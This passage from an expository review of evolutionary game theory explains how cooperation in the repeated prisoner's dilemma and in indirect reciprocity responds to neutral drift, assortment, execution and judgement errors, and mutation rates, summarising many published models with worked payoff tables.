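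They treated a population as being at a strategy if at least 90% of it played that strategy. Whenever the population left an equilibrium, they recorded whether it had left through an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant is followed by an advantageous one. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of departures in populations above 500, and for up to 100% in populations of 1,000. Small populations often leave equilibria by chance, when a disadvantageous mutant takes over, and this becomes rarer as the population grows.

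García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies cannot end the cycles, because the theorem holds at any level of sophistication. They expect the way new strategies arise to matter more. *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, by García and Traulsen, supports this. According to Nowak's summary, mutations that changed a strategy one response at a time led to less cooperation than mutations that picked a new strategy at random. A 63% hurdle that one small mutation can begin to overcome may matter more than a 10% hurdle that requires several mutations in the right order.

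### What changes when players meet their own kind

In *Direct reciprocity in structured populations* (2012), van Veelen, García, Rand and Nowak allowed any finite automaton as a mutant. They found that with reciprocity alone, populations oscillated endlessly between cooperation and defection, and defection was substantially more common. They had expected repetition to do better because it was considered a powerful mechanism for cooperation.

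They then added assortment, a tendency to meet players with the same strategy more often than under random matching. It can arise when people interact mostly with neighbours or relatives. A small amount of assortment was enough to produce high levels of cooperation, mostly through conditional strategies.

The running example suggests why a little assortment is enough. Suppose each player meets a partner of its own kind with probability α and a random member of the population otherwise. A rare TFT player among defectors then earns 20α − (1 − α), which is positive once α exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Defectors are then no longer hard to invade, and TFT players become somewhat harder to undermine.

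| Chance of meeting one's own kind (α) | Can a rare TFT player gain among defectors? | ALLC share above which a rare defector gains among TFT players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 63% |
| 5% | yes, just | 67% |
| 10% | yes | 71% |
| 20% | yes | 81% |
| 30% | yes | 95% |
| 1/3 or more | yes | none, ALLC itself resists defectors |

When assortment α is between 5% and a third, a single mutant can invade defection directly, while cooperation can still be invaded only indirectly. The population continues to cycle, but returning to cooperation is much easier than losing it. Once α reaches c/b, which is a third here, cooperation no longer needs reciprocity.

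### Do exact ties matter outside the models?

André objects in *Evolutionary parsimony* that mutants with exactly the residents' payoff are a degenerate case, unlikely to occur in biological systems, so selection that works through them is largely a theoretical artifact. In his model, a mutant can invade only if it does strictly better against the residents, so ALLC never displaces TFT.

This complaint is fair for many ties, which vanish if a payoff changes slightly. But the tie between TFT and ALLC survives any change in b, c or δ, because the two strategies behave identically as long as nobody defects. The point is stronger in cultural evolution, because an imitator who has only seen cooperation cannot copy the role model's response to defection.

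The tie between TFT and ALLC may break in favour of ALLC. If more complicated strategies carry a small cost, ALLC no longer needs luck to spread among TFT players, because TFT needs an automaton with two states and ALLC needs only one. STFT is more complicated than ALLD, so the same cost hinders the path out of defection. Van Veelen and Garcia (2019), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, proved that with small complexity costs ALLD has a uniform invasion barrier, meaning one minimum size that holds against every possible mutant. According to the 2012 version of the same work, ALLD is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in that setting. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, found that mistakes also favour ALLC over TFT, although less brittle strategies than TFT can benefit from mistakes.

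Mutants that earn nearly, but not exactly, the same as the residents also seem able to open the way for defectors. In Nowak's simulations, every response has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being cooperation and at least the same chance of being defection, so strategies that behave differently after a defection rarely earn exactly the same. Even so, populations typically lost cooperation by drifting towards reciprocators who were too lenient.

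Cooperation based on reputation has a similar weakness. Murase and Hilbe, in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024), studied players who form their opinions of others independently. A mutant that ignores reputations and cooperates at random, at the residents' average rate, earns the same as the residents whatever its share of the population. Observers cannot tell it from a player who helps selectively, because their opinions of the recipient are unrelated to the helper's. Murase and Hilbe concluded that no norm can keep this mutant from drifting in. Random cooperators treat defectors the same as everyone else, so their spread weakens the punishment that conditional cooperation depends on. Murase and Hilbe left open whether a mixture of norms could do better.

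### Strategies that resist replacement, and payoffs that evolve

Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, call a strategy evolutionary robust if selection does not favor its replacement by any single mutant. This property is weaker than van Veelen's similarly named one, because an evolutionary robust strategy may have neutral mutants that are not evolutionary robust themselves.

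For matches that never end, they worked out every robust strategy with a memory of one round. These strategies fall into three classes, in which two players with the same strategy cooperate, defect, or alternate between the two. In simulations, populations were close to one of these classes more than 97% of the time.

Writing the four response probabilities in the usual order as (p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄), a self-cooperating strategy in the donation game is robust if

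$$p_1 = 1,\qquad p_3 < \frac{b}{c}(1-p_2),\qquad p_4 < \left(\frac{b}{c}-1\right)(1-p_2).$$

The conditions limit how generously a strategy responds after a defection. With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT and WSLS satisfy them and ALLC does not. GTFT satisfies them if it forgives fewer than 2/3 of defections. This matches the ceiling on the ALLC share found earlier because a persistent defector does as well, on average, against a population of one-third TFT and two-thirds ALLC as against players who each forgive two-thirds of the time.

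Any two self-cooperating strategies earn the same against each other, so a population can drift from the robust ones to the others. What matters is how much of the class is robust. Integrating Stewart and Plotkin's conditions over all possible responses gives these shares:

| b/c | Robust share of self-cooperating strategies | Robust share of self-defecting strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 13% |
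| 2 | 46% | 21% |
| 1.25 | 10% | 37% |

Stewart and Plotkin then let payoffs mutate as well as strategies. They assumed that a larger benefit always comes with a larger cost, b = 1.25c + 1.75, and started populations of 100 players at b = 3 and c = 1. At first most populations cooperated, and among cooperators a mutation that raises b and c together is profitable, because b − c = 0.25c + 1.75 also rises. But b/c falls from 3 towards 1.25, and g rises from 1/2 towards 4. As the table shows, most of the cooperative strategies that could resist invasion no longer can, and defection takes over. Average payoffs often fell even as the reward for mutual cooperation kept growing.

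Cooperation still collapsed under weaker selection, smaller mutations to strategies and rarer mutations to payoffs, but the outcome depended on the trade-off between benefits and costs. If benefits could rise while costs stayed the same, cooperation remained stable. If costs rose faster than benefits and each player's mutations affected only that player's own payoffs, self-cooperating strategies became more common. The collapse is therefore best read as a risk under one plausible trade-off, not as a general law.

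Population size may matter just as much. Nowak studied much larger populations with frequent mutations, where most new strategies cooperated with probabilities near 0 or 1. In a donation game with c/b of about 0.95, players with a two-round memory reached 54% of the maximum payoff in a population of 100, 97% in one of 1,000 and 99% in one of 10,000. With 1,000 or more players, high cooperation persisted up to c/b = 0.997. Nowak attributes this to mutation maintaining a diverse community of strategies in a large population, which slows the drift to ALLC. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak had described this effect in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023).

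Stewart and Plotkin's trade-off never pushes c/b above 0.8, well inside the range where Nowak's large populations cooperate. Much of the collapse of cooperation in their model may therefore be due to having only 100 players and drawing new strategies uniformly from the whole range. However, Nowak kept payoffs fixed, so it is unclear whether a large population would stay cooperative while its payoffs evolved.

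## Mistakes in acting and in judging others

In the tests so far, players always carry out their strategies correctly. The third test gives every player a small probability ε of making the wrong move in each round, then uses the recomputed payoffs to check again whether any mutant earns more than the residents.

Mistakes damage cooperation among the residents, which makes a steady state harder to sustain. But they also break payoff ties, which can protect the residents from neutral mutants.

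### One accidental defection

Suppose two players have been cooperating and one of them, Ann, defects by accident. The table gives the moves that follow if neither makes another mistake, with Ann's move first and her partner Bob's second. GTFT players forgive a defection with probability x.

| Round | Two TFT players | Two GTFT players | Two WSLS players |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake | D, C | D, C | D, C |
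| 1 later | C, D | C, D with probability 1 − x, otherwise C, C | D, D |
| 2 later | D, C | D, C with probability (1 − x)², otherwise C, C | C, C |
| 3 later | C, D | C, D with probability (1 − x)³, otherwise C, C | C, C |

The TFT pair never recovers on its own. The players take turns defecting, as when TFT meets STFT, and average (3 − 1)/2 = 1 a round in the running example, instead of 2.

Two GTFT players also retaliate in turn after a mistaken defection, until one of them forgives. If each forgives a defection with probability x, the mistake causes (1 − x)/x further defections on average, or two when x = 1/3.

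The WSLS pair returns to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. Ann's accidental defection earned her 3, so she defects again, while Bob earned −1 and switches to defection. Both then earn 0, so both switch back to cooperation.

### Tit-for-tat's long-run payoff

A second mistake can end the TFT pair's alternation in two ways. If the player whose turn it is to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player whose turn it is to cooperate defects, both defect until somebody slips again. A long match therefore moves between three phases:

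- The pair leaves mutual cooperation when either player slips, at a rate of about 2ε per round, and starts to alternate.
- It leaves alternation for mutual cooperation at a rate of about ε, and for mutual defection at the same rate.
- It leaves mutual defection when either player slips, at a rate of about 2ε, and starts to alternate again.

In the long run the pair must enter each phase as often as it leaves it. Alternation therefore takes up half of the match, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection a quarter each. Alternation pays (T + S)/2 on average, so the long-run payoff is

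$$\frac{R}{4}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{T+S}{2}+\frac{P}{4}=\frac{R+S+T+P}{4}.$$

This is 1 in the running example, half of what full cooperation pays. With Axelrod's payoffs it is 2.25 instead of 3.

Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022), in *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, treat a match between any two strategies that look back one round as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. This lets them calculate how often each of the four outcomes occurs. For two TFT players, each outcome occurs exactly a quarter of the time.

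The error rate cancels out, so even one mistake in a million moves halves TFT's payoff if the match is long enough, and rarer mistakes only delay the loss. In the running example, the expected payoff in round t is 1 + (1 − 2ε)^t. With a 1% error rate, it falls from 2 to 1.5 after about 34 rounds. Matches last only ten rounds on average, so TFT's expected total against itself falls from 20 to 18.3.

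### How mistakes break ties

Without mistakes, ALLC ties with TFT, GTFT and WSLS residents. A 1% error rate in the running example breaks all three ties:

| Residents | Residents earn | A rare ALLC player earns | A rare ALLD player earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 18.31 | 19.54 | 3.40 |
| GTFT, forgiving a third of defections | 19.51 | 19.62 | 12.14 |
| WSLS | 19.45 | 15.94 | 15.69 |

Mistakes let selection drive the first step of an indirect invasion, the spread of ALLC among TFT players, which is neutral in the error-free game. ALLC never answers an accidental defection with another, so it avoids long runs of retaliation. Under the replicator equation, it grows to about 93% of the population, well past the 63% at which defectors gain in the error-free game. A rare ALLD player then earns about 27.8, while the residents earn 19.8.

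GTFT has the same weakness on a smaller scale. A cooperative act towards a GTFT player costs c, and in a long match it raises the chance of cooperation in return by (1 − 2ε)(1 − x). The return covers the cost exactly when

$$x = 1-\frac{c}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,b},$$

which is about 66% with b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% error rate. If GTFT players forgive less often than this, ALLC gains on them, and if they forgive more often, ALLD does. At exactly this level every strategy earns the same against them, so GTFT is a best reply to itself but has countless neutral mutants.

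WSLS resists invasion by both mutants. A WSLS player who accidentally defects against an ALLC player gets a payoff of 3 and keeps defecting because that payoff is high. Unconditional cooperators therefore do badly among WSLS players, and the drift that undermines TFT never starts.

However, WSLS defends less well against defectors. In a long match, a WSLS player cooperates with a persistent defector every second round, so the defector averages b/2 per round. Two WSLS players average about b − c when mistakes are rare, so the defector earns less than they do only if b > 2c. Park and colleagues note that WSLS is an ESS when this condition holds and errors are sufficiently rare.

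The same condition follows from a single deliberate defection, which gains T − R at once and loses R − P in the next round. In the scaled game, WSLS needs g < 1, or g < δ when a match may end after each round. Axelrod's payoffs, used in the tournaments that made TFT famous, give g = 1, so WSLS fails there.

### Boyd's condition

Boyd and Lorberbaum's instability theorem relies on mutants that differ from the residents only in situations that never arise. When players make mistakes, every sequence of moves occurs with some probability, so such a mutant earns a different payoff.

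In *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, Boyd shows that a pure strategy can be stable when players make mistakes, provided it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of behaviour, including sequences that arise only through errors.

TFT fails this condition because a player does better by ignoring a TFT partner's accidental defection than by retaliating. The expected total payoff from then on is 20 for ignoring it and 11.1 for retaliating.

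Boyd showed that a modified version of TFT does meet the condition. In this version, which later writers call contrite tit-for-tat, a player who has defected by mistake accepts one round of retaliation without defecting in return, after which cooperation resumes. WSLS also meets the condition when g < δ.

ALLD also meets this condition, because defection is the best response to a player who always defects, whatever the history of play. Mistakes can therefore make either cooperation or universal defection evolutionarily stable, and Boyd's result does not predict which one a population will reach.

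The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin came closer to a prediction in 1990. They found that in endless matches where only the long-run average payoff counts, and among strategies of limited complexity, only efficient outcomes are evolutionarily stable when players sometimes make mistakes. Roughly, mutants in an inefficient population can use an unusual move to recognise each other and then cooperate. This signal doesn't lower their long-run average payoff, but it would lower their payoff in matches that may end at any moment.

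Mistakes often protect residents only slightly against mutants. A mutant that differs from the residents only after a mistake loses payoff roughly in proportion to the error rate ε, and one that differs only after two mistakes in quick succession loses roughly in proportion to ε². In a small population, chance can easily outweigh such differences.

### Players who take turns

WSLS recovers quickly only if both players move at the same time. People who exchange favours usually act in turn, and then WSLS cannot repair a mistake. Suppose Ann defects by accident and Bob, moving next, defects in response. Ann sees mutual defection and switches to cooperation, but Bob has just gained by defecting, so he defects again. If nobody slips again, the moves repeat in a cycle of two defections and one cooperation, so each player cooperates in only a third of their turns.

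Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculated payoffs for 26 simple strategies in this setting, with b = 3, c = 1, a 5% error rate and 100 moves per player. Two ALLC players earned 190 each, two WSLS players 106.5 each and two TFT players 104.5 each. Two Forgiver players earned 174.8 each. Forgiver answers a defection with one defection, then cooperates again whatever the opponent did.

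TFT and unconditional cooperators can invade Forgiver, so it is not an ESS. But under the replicator equation, 77% of random starting populations settled into a stable mixture in which about 83% of players used Forgiver. A few WSLS players survived in this mixture by exploiting the unconditional cooperators, which kept the cooperators from spreading further. Higher error rates made a population less likely to reach the mixture. Zagorsky and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture's stability depends partly on their short list of strategies.

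Park and colleagues identified every strategy with a memory of one round that sustains full cooperation as a Nash equilibrium when players take turns. Without mistakes, there are as many of these strategies as when players move simultaneously. With mistakes, each must cooperate after mutual defection with the same exact probability, about 65% when b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 2%. At this probability, ALLC and TFT earn as much as the residents. None of the cooperative strategies is therefore an ESS, and the population can drift again, although mistakes were supposed to prevent this.

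In their simulations, errors reduced cooperation more when players took turns than when they moved at the same time. But the gap was often small, because even an evolutionarily stable strategy is eventually replaced in a finite population, and the level of cooperation also depends on how soon cooperation reappears.

### Reputations that everyone shares

In indirect reciprocity, people help strangers who have helped others. One player, the donor, can pay c to give a randomly chosen recipient b, and onlookers then label the donor good or bad. An error of judgement means that somebody receives the wrong label. A social norm combines a rule for whom to help with a rule for how to judge. The simplest norms have everyone help only people they consider good, and they differ in how onlookers judge the donor:

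| What the donor does | Scoring | Simple Standing | Stern Judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

Scoring cannot sustain full cooperation once errors occur, because anyone who refuses to help a bad person becomes bad too, so one mistake sets off a chain of refusals. In 2004 Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched 4,096 norms in which judgements may also depend on the donor's earlier reputation. Only eight, known as the leading eight (L1 to L8), kept cooperation both high and evolutionarily stable. They include Simple Standing (L3) and Stern Judging (L6).

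That search assumed that everyone holds the same opinion of each person. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, derived the exact conditions for stability under this assumption, for any error rate. A donor should help whenever

(increase in the chance of a good label) × (long-run value of a good label) > c.

A norm is an ESS if this inequality holds in every situation where the norm requires help, and the reverse inequality holds wherever it requires refusal.

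Under Stern Judging, a good label is worth exactly b. If onlookers assign the wrong label with probability μ, helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good label from μ to 1 − μ, so Stern Judging is stable when (1 − 2μ)b > c. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds as long as fewer than a third of labels are wrong. If instead 5% of labels are wrong, donors fail to carry out 5% of intended help, and onlookers mistake 5% of refusals for help, the required b/c is only about 1.23. As errors become very rare, all of the leading eight are stable whenever b > c.

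When everyone shares the same opinion of each person, that opinion can be wrong, but people don't disagree about it. If someone is wrongly judged bad, everyone treats them as bad and understands why others refuse to help them, and they can regain a good label at the next opportunity.

The newest and largest search, Peña, Garcia and Handfield's *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), also assumes shared opinions. It evaluated 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging, with 2% of intended cooperation failing and 2% of labels wrong. The games included some in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate and others in which each player does best by matching the other. A cluster of 1,024 combinations was both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, people in good standing help the good and refuse the bad, and onlookers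 label as good exactly those who follow the rule for acting.

All of the leading eight were stable in every prisoner's dilemma when errors were very rare, but only L2 and L6 belong to the cluster. L2, also called Consistent Standing, was the only one to remain stable in every type of game. Under L2, people in bad standing make amends by helping everyone, much as a contrite tit-for-tat player accepts retaliation.

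Errors can do more damage in groups than in pairs. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that cooperation is stable when people help only if every co-player is good. If 95% of people are good, a person's four co-players are all good only about 81% of the time. Mistaken defections and undeserved bad labels can then push a population past a tipping point at which good reputations collapse. An undeserved good label can instead start a gradual recovery.

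### Opinions that differ from person to person

Cooperation is much harder to sustain when people form their opinions separately. Suppose everyone has a good reputation and uses Stern Judging, but Carl misjudges one act and now sees Bob as bad. If someone helps Bob, Carl labels the helper bad, while everyone else labels the helper good. If Carl refuses to help Bob, he thinks he has acted correctly, but the others label him bad.

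Under Stern Judging, two onlookers who disagree about the recipient always disagree about the donor, unless one of them makes another error. The chance that two onlookers agree therefore approaches one half. If each judgement is wrong with probability e, the excess over one half is multiplied by (1 − 2e)² with each round of judgements, so it shrinks by 19% when e is 5%. Errors ruin TFT through nearly the same arithmetic, and in both cases a lower error rate only delays the outcome.

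Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, simulated each of the leading eight in competition with ALLC and ALLD. Their populations had 50 players, with b = 5 and c = 1. Each onlooker saw 90% of interactions and misread 5% of what they saw. Players imitated successful others and occasionally adopted a random strategy.

| Norm | Share of time players used the norm | Share of time players used ALLD |
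|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | 30.0% | 65.8% |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | 89.1% | 10.6% |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | 0.5% | 99.4% |
| L4 | 0.1% | 99.8% |
| L5 | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| L6 (Stern Judging) | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| L7 (Staying) | 24.4% | 70.1% |
| L8 (Judging) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

L8's 50% involves no cooperation, because its users end up considering everyone bad. L1 and L7 go through a cycle in which ALLC invades the norm, ALLD invades ALLC, and the norm eventually returns. L2 resists invasion, but it recovers from each disagreement so slowly that new errors occur first. Even if onlookers see every interaction, cooperation in a population that uses only L2 drops below 70% once the error rate exceeds 5%.

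Simple Standing does better in Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023), which considers an infinite population and all 16 norms that judge donors by their action and the recipient's reputation. Simple Standing was an ESS over a range of b/c, with a cooperation rate of about 1 − 2e when errors are rare. Stern Judging was never an ESS, whatever the benefit and however rare the errors. Simple Standing does better because onlookers who use it label every helper good, so they agree about helpers even when they disagree about the recipient.

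Simple Standing is stable only when b/c is neither too low nor too high. With 10% of judgements wrong, it is stable at b/c = 3, but at b/c = 20 players who consider everyone good invade. When help is very valuable, being too strict by mistake lowers a player's payoff more than being too generous does. ALLC invades TFT for the same reason.

Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute their disagreement with Hilbe and colleagues to the use of different criteria. To be an ESS, a norm must repel rare mutants when the population already uses it, whereas its success in the simulations also depends on chance takeovers and on whether it can return after defectors have won. Simple Standing does poorly at returning. In a population split equally between Simple Standing, ALLC and ALLD, its users considered 31% of defectors good, because refusing to help another defector earns a good label. Simple Standing may therefore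 be hard to displace once it is common, but also hard to establish.

Perret, Krellner and Han (2021), in *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, report the result least favorable to cooperation. They compared 258 strategies, including many that also take the donor's earlier reputation into account. Fifteen cooperative strategies were stable without errors, but with errors of a noticeable size, ALLD was the only ESS. The cooperative residents then helped each other less and sometimes treated very lenient mutants better than they treated each other.

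This result is compatible with Simple Standing's success if one of the extra strategies can invade Simple Standing. The narrower comparison could not have detected this because it left those strategies out. Together, the two studies support cooperation under private errors only against a limited set of mutants.

The problem comes largely from the disagreements, so removing them should help. Hilbe and colleagues suggest gossip and discussion, which would move a population back towards shared opinions. People could also keep a numerical score of each other instead of a single good or bad label, so that one misjudgement rarely changes how they treat someone. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, such scoring raised the use of L1, L2 and L7 to more than 80% of the time, while L3 to L6 still lost to ALLD.

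### When mistakes stabilise cooperation

Mistakes stabilise cooperation when the residents' reaction to a defection is the best available reply and restores cooperation quickly. WSLS meets both conditions when players move simultaneously and b > 2c, and the leading eight meet them when everyone shares the same opinions. Mistakes destroy cooperation when one error leads to more errors or more retaliation, as with TFT in long matches and with Stern Judging when opinions are private. In other cases mistakes may have little effect, as with GTFT, whose neutral mutants remain neutral at the balanced level of forgiveness.

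Which strategies can arise also matters. Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated pairs who took turns transferring any part of an endowment, with each transfer doubled. A strategy consisted of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. When two numbers described a strategy, players could match, raise or lower what they received, and cooperation evolved and lasted. With a third number, a strategy could also raise low transfers and lower high ones. Cooperation still appeared but always collapsed, because cooperators drifted into versions of their strategy that these mutants could exploit.

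Because mistakes can limit drift in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Efferson and colleagues reran all the simulations with random deviations from the intended transfers. When strategies consisted of three or four numbers, the results were nearly the same, so mistakes did not restore cooperation. When strategies consisted of two numbers, mistakes slowed the spread of cooperative strategies so much that repeated interaction alone no longer produced cooperation within the simulated time. Mistakes probably didn't help because transfers vary continuously, so a small mistake reveals little about how a strategy would respond to a serious defection.

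## Continual random choice of strategies

In the fourth test, players drop their strategy at a constant rate u and pick another at random from the full list, regardless of payoff. No strategy then disappears for good, so a population of only cooperators can no longer be a steady state. The question is where the population settles instead, and whether most play there is still cooperative.

### The replicator equation with mutation

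With n strategies to choose from, random choice adds one term to the replicator equation:

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i\,(f_i-\bar f) + u\left(\tfrac{1}{n}-x_i\right)$$

Because players keep trying other strategies, strategy i loses players at rate ux_i and gains them at rate u/n. The new term therefore pulls every strategy's share towards 1/n. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics of multigames with mutations* (Roy, Nag Chowdhury and colleagues, 2022) uses a two-strategy version of this term for a population of cooperators and defectors.

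Suppose that TFT and ALLD are the only strategies in the running example, and let y be ALLD's share. The equation becomes

$$\dot{y} = -y(1-y)(17-18y) + u\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-y\right).$$

Without mutation, both all TFT and all ALLD are stable. Mutation moves the first and can abolish the second:

| u | Share of ALLD in the cooperative steady state | Share of TFT in the defecting steady state |
|---|---|---|
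| 0.01 | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | no such state |
| 1 | 2.9% | no such state |
| 10 | 26% | no such state |

The defecting state disappears when u exceeds about 0.029. Among defectors, TFT earns more than ALLD once its share of the population passes 1/18. Below that share, selection removes TFT players, but never faster than about 1.4% of the population per unit of time. If random choice adds them faster than that, their share passes 1/18. Even a population that starts as all defectors then ends up almost entirely TFT.

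The cooperative state is much harder to eliminate because selection removes defectors from a TFT population at a rate of 17, but removes TFT players from a population of defectors at a rate of only 1. These values of u scale with the payoffs, so if every payoff were ten times larger, u would also have to be ten times larger to have the same effect.

### Why a few defectors keep ALLC in check

When ALLC is on the list of strategies, random choice keeps adding ALLC players, who make it easier for defectors to spread. But it also keeps adding defectors, and these give TFT an advantage over ALLC. If a share d of the population defects, TFT loses 1 in each match against a defector and ALLC loses 10. They earn the same in all other matches, so TFT earns an average of 9d more per match than ALLC.

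When d is zero, TFT and ALLC tie, and ALLC can spread by chance, as in an indirect invasion. When d is 2%, TFT leads by 0.18 in a total of about 20. This lead is small but consistent, so ALLC can spread by chance only if the population is small enough for random variation to outweigh it.

In an infinite population, the three-strategy equation has a cooperative steady state with about 64% TFT, 36% ALLC and a share of defectors close to u/22. Random choice moves TFT and ALLC towards equal shares, while TFT's payoff lead of 9d over ALLC shifts the balance towards TFT. Both effects are proportional to u, so the 64:36 split hardly depends on u as long as u is small. ALLC stays well below the 63% at which defectors would gain.

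### When the steady state turns into a cycle

The balance changes if keeping track of a partner's moves lowers a TFT player's payoff by a small amount k. In the running example, TFT's lead over ALLC is then 9d − k, so ALLC gains on TFT whenever the defector share d is below k/9.

Toupo, Rand and Strogatz studied this case in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using Axelrod's payoffs and average payoffs per round. Their equation ties mutation to reproduction:

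$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_j x_j f_j Q_{ji} - x_i \bar f$$

Here Q_ji is the probability that a player who would have used strategy j ends up with strategy i. Successful strategies therefore produce more mutants. Adding a constant to every payoff also strengthens mutation, unlike in the simpler equation above.

In the model, TFT earns d − k more than ALLC, where d is the defectors' share of the population. If k is 0.04, ALLC gains on TFT while defectors make up less than 4% of the population. Once TFT falls to about half the population, defectors earn more than both other strategies and multiply. When defectors become common, TFT again earns more than ALLC.

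Without mutation, this sequence ends in universal defection for any positive k. Mutation makes it possible for the three-strategy replicator equation to have a limit cycle, an isolated loop that nearby populations approach and then follow. Toupo and colleagues found a stable limit cycle for some values of u and k in each of the six cases where a single strategy mutates into one other. They also found one when every strategy mutates into both of the others.

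When ALLD players sometimes mutate to ALLC, with u = 0.08 and k = 0.04, the equations have a steady state with about 8% ALLD, 41% TFT and 51% ALLC. This state is unstable, and the population circles around it. ALLD is nearly absent for most of each cycle and returns in brief spikes. The same parameter values also give a second attractor, with about 90% ALLD and 10% ALLC, so the starting point determines whether the population cooperates most of the time or hardly at all.

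As u and k change, a stable mixture of the three strategies starts to oscillate (a Hopf bifurcation). The resulting cycle widens until it meets an unstable steady state and vanishes (a homoclinic bifurcation). Beyond that point, nearly every population ends up defecting. Under uniform mutation, there are also values of u and k for which the defecting state no longer exists and every population approaches the cycle.

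Cycles exist for arbitrarily small u, provided that k is also small enough. Toupo and colleagues conjecture that this holds for any pattern of mutation, but they checked only a few patterns, and only informally. Their results cover an infinite population with three strategies. The results show that a cooperative steady state can fail this test without cooperation disappearing, since average cooperation along a cycle may still be high.

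### The valley and the hump

In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak measured the effect of u in finite populations with many strategies. Their players use reactive strategies, which consist of a probability p of cooperating after the partner cooperated and a probability q of cooperating after the partner defected. Matches never end, and b is 1.

Each of 100 players in turn gets a chance to revise their strategy. The player draws p and q at random with probability u, and otherwise imitates by Nowak's rule with a selection strength of 10. The simulations ran for at least a billion updates.

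At u = 1 nobody imitates anyone, and exactly half of all moves are cooperative, whatever the cost. As u falls, cooperation changes direction twice:

- It first drops towards zero. In a crowd of random strategies, ALLD earns the most, and imitation now spreads it.
- At u of about 0.1 it jumps, and it comes close to 100% near u = 0.01.
- At u of about 0.0001 it is back near zero.

Tkadlec and colleagues call the first dip in cooperation the "valley" and the peak the "hump". The best mutation rates for reactive strategies in a population of 100 lie between 0.01 and 0.03. The hump matters most when the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b is high. If mutations are very rare, populations cooperate little once c/b exceeds 1/2, but with a mutation rate of u = 0.01 they still cooperate at high levels.

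To find the cause, they cut the list to ALLD, ALLC and a GTFT that forgives one defection in ten, with c/b = 0.7. The payoffs per round are:

| Payoff to the row player | against ALLD | against GTFT | against ALLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| GTFT | −0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| ALLC | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Cooperation is more fragile here than in the running example. Defectors gain once ALLC makes up 22% of an otherwise GTFT population, since 0.1 × 0.78 + 0.22 is about 0.3.

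| u | What the population does |
|---|---|
| 1 | each strategy has about a third of the players, and 57% of moves are cooperative |
| about 0.025 to 0.06 | mostly GTFT, with a cooperation rate of about 0.9 |
| below about 0.004 | nearly everyone plays ALLD nearly all the time |

When mutations are this rare, a GTFT population contains no defectors most of the time, so ALLC can spread by drift and ALLD can then invade. At intermediate u, some defectors are always present. If their share is d, GTFT earns 0.63d more than ALLC (the counterpart of 9d in the running example), which keeps ALLC from spreading by drift. Mutation also makes defection less stable. When only GTFT and ALLD are present, GTFT does better once its share exceeds about 26%, and a steady supply of GTFT mutants makes it more likely to reach that share by chance.

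A further experiment supports this explanation. When Tkadlec and colleagues replaced ALLC with a second copy of ALLD, cooperation was high at every sufficiently low mutation rate, even though two-thirds of mutants were now defectors. Drift to ALLC therefore ruins cooperation at low u. For the original three strategies, they proved that the cooperation rate tends to zero as the population grows if mutations are rare enough.

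The hump also appeared when half of all mutants were ALLD, when players remembered both players' last moves, and when they chose among all deterministic strategies with a two-round memory. In the three-strategy model at c/b = 0.6, it even appeared without mutation if players kept their own strategy but sometimes played a match with a random one. At c/b = 0.7, this variant never raised cooperation above one half. Random play that others cannot copy breaks the tie between GTFT and ALLC, but it does not add reciprocators for others to copy.

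In these simulations, a varied supply of mutants mostly hurts defectors, although Boyd and Lorberbaum's theorem had suggested that it threatens every resident strategy equally. The theorem concerns the worst combination of mutants, which uniform random draws seldom produce and maintain for long.

### Where else random choice helps, and where it does not

Others have also found that cooperation is highest within a limited range of mutation rates. Nowak finds that very strong selection narrows this range in large populations. In *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024), players can reciprocate towards whoever helped them, people with good reputations, or anyone. Cooperation by direct reciprocity was stable at a mutation rate of 0.1, and cooperation fell to about 50% when the rate was much higher or lower.

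Random choice can help those who free ride on punishers instead of the punishers. In *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) simulated a public goods game in groups of five drawn from 100 players. Contributors pay 1 into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally among all five, so each contributor gets back only 0.6 of their own money. Punishers contribute and also pay 0.3 to fine each defector 1.

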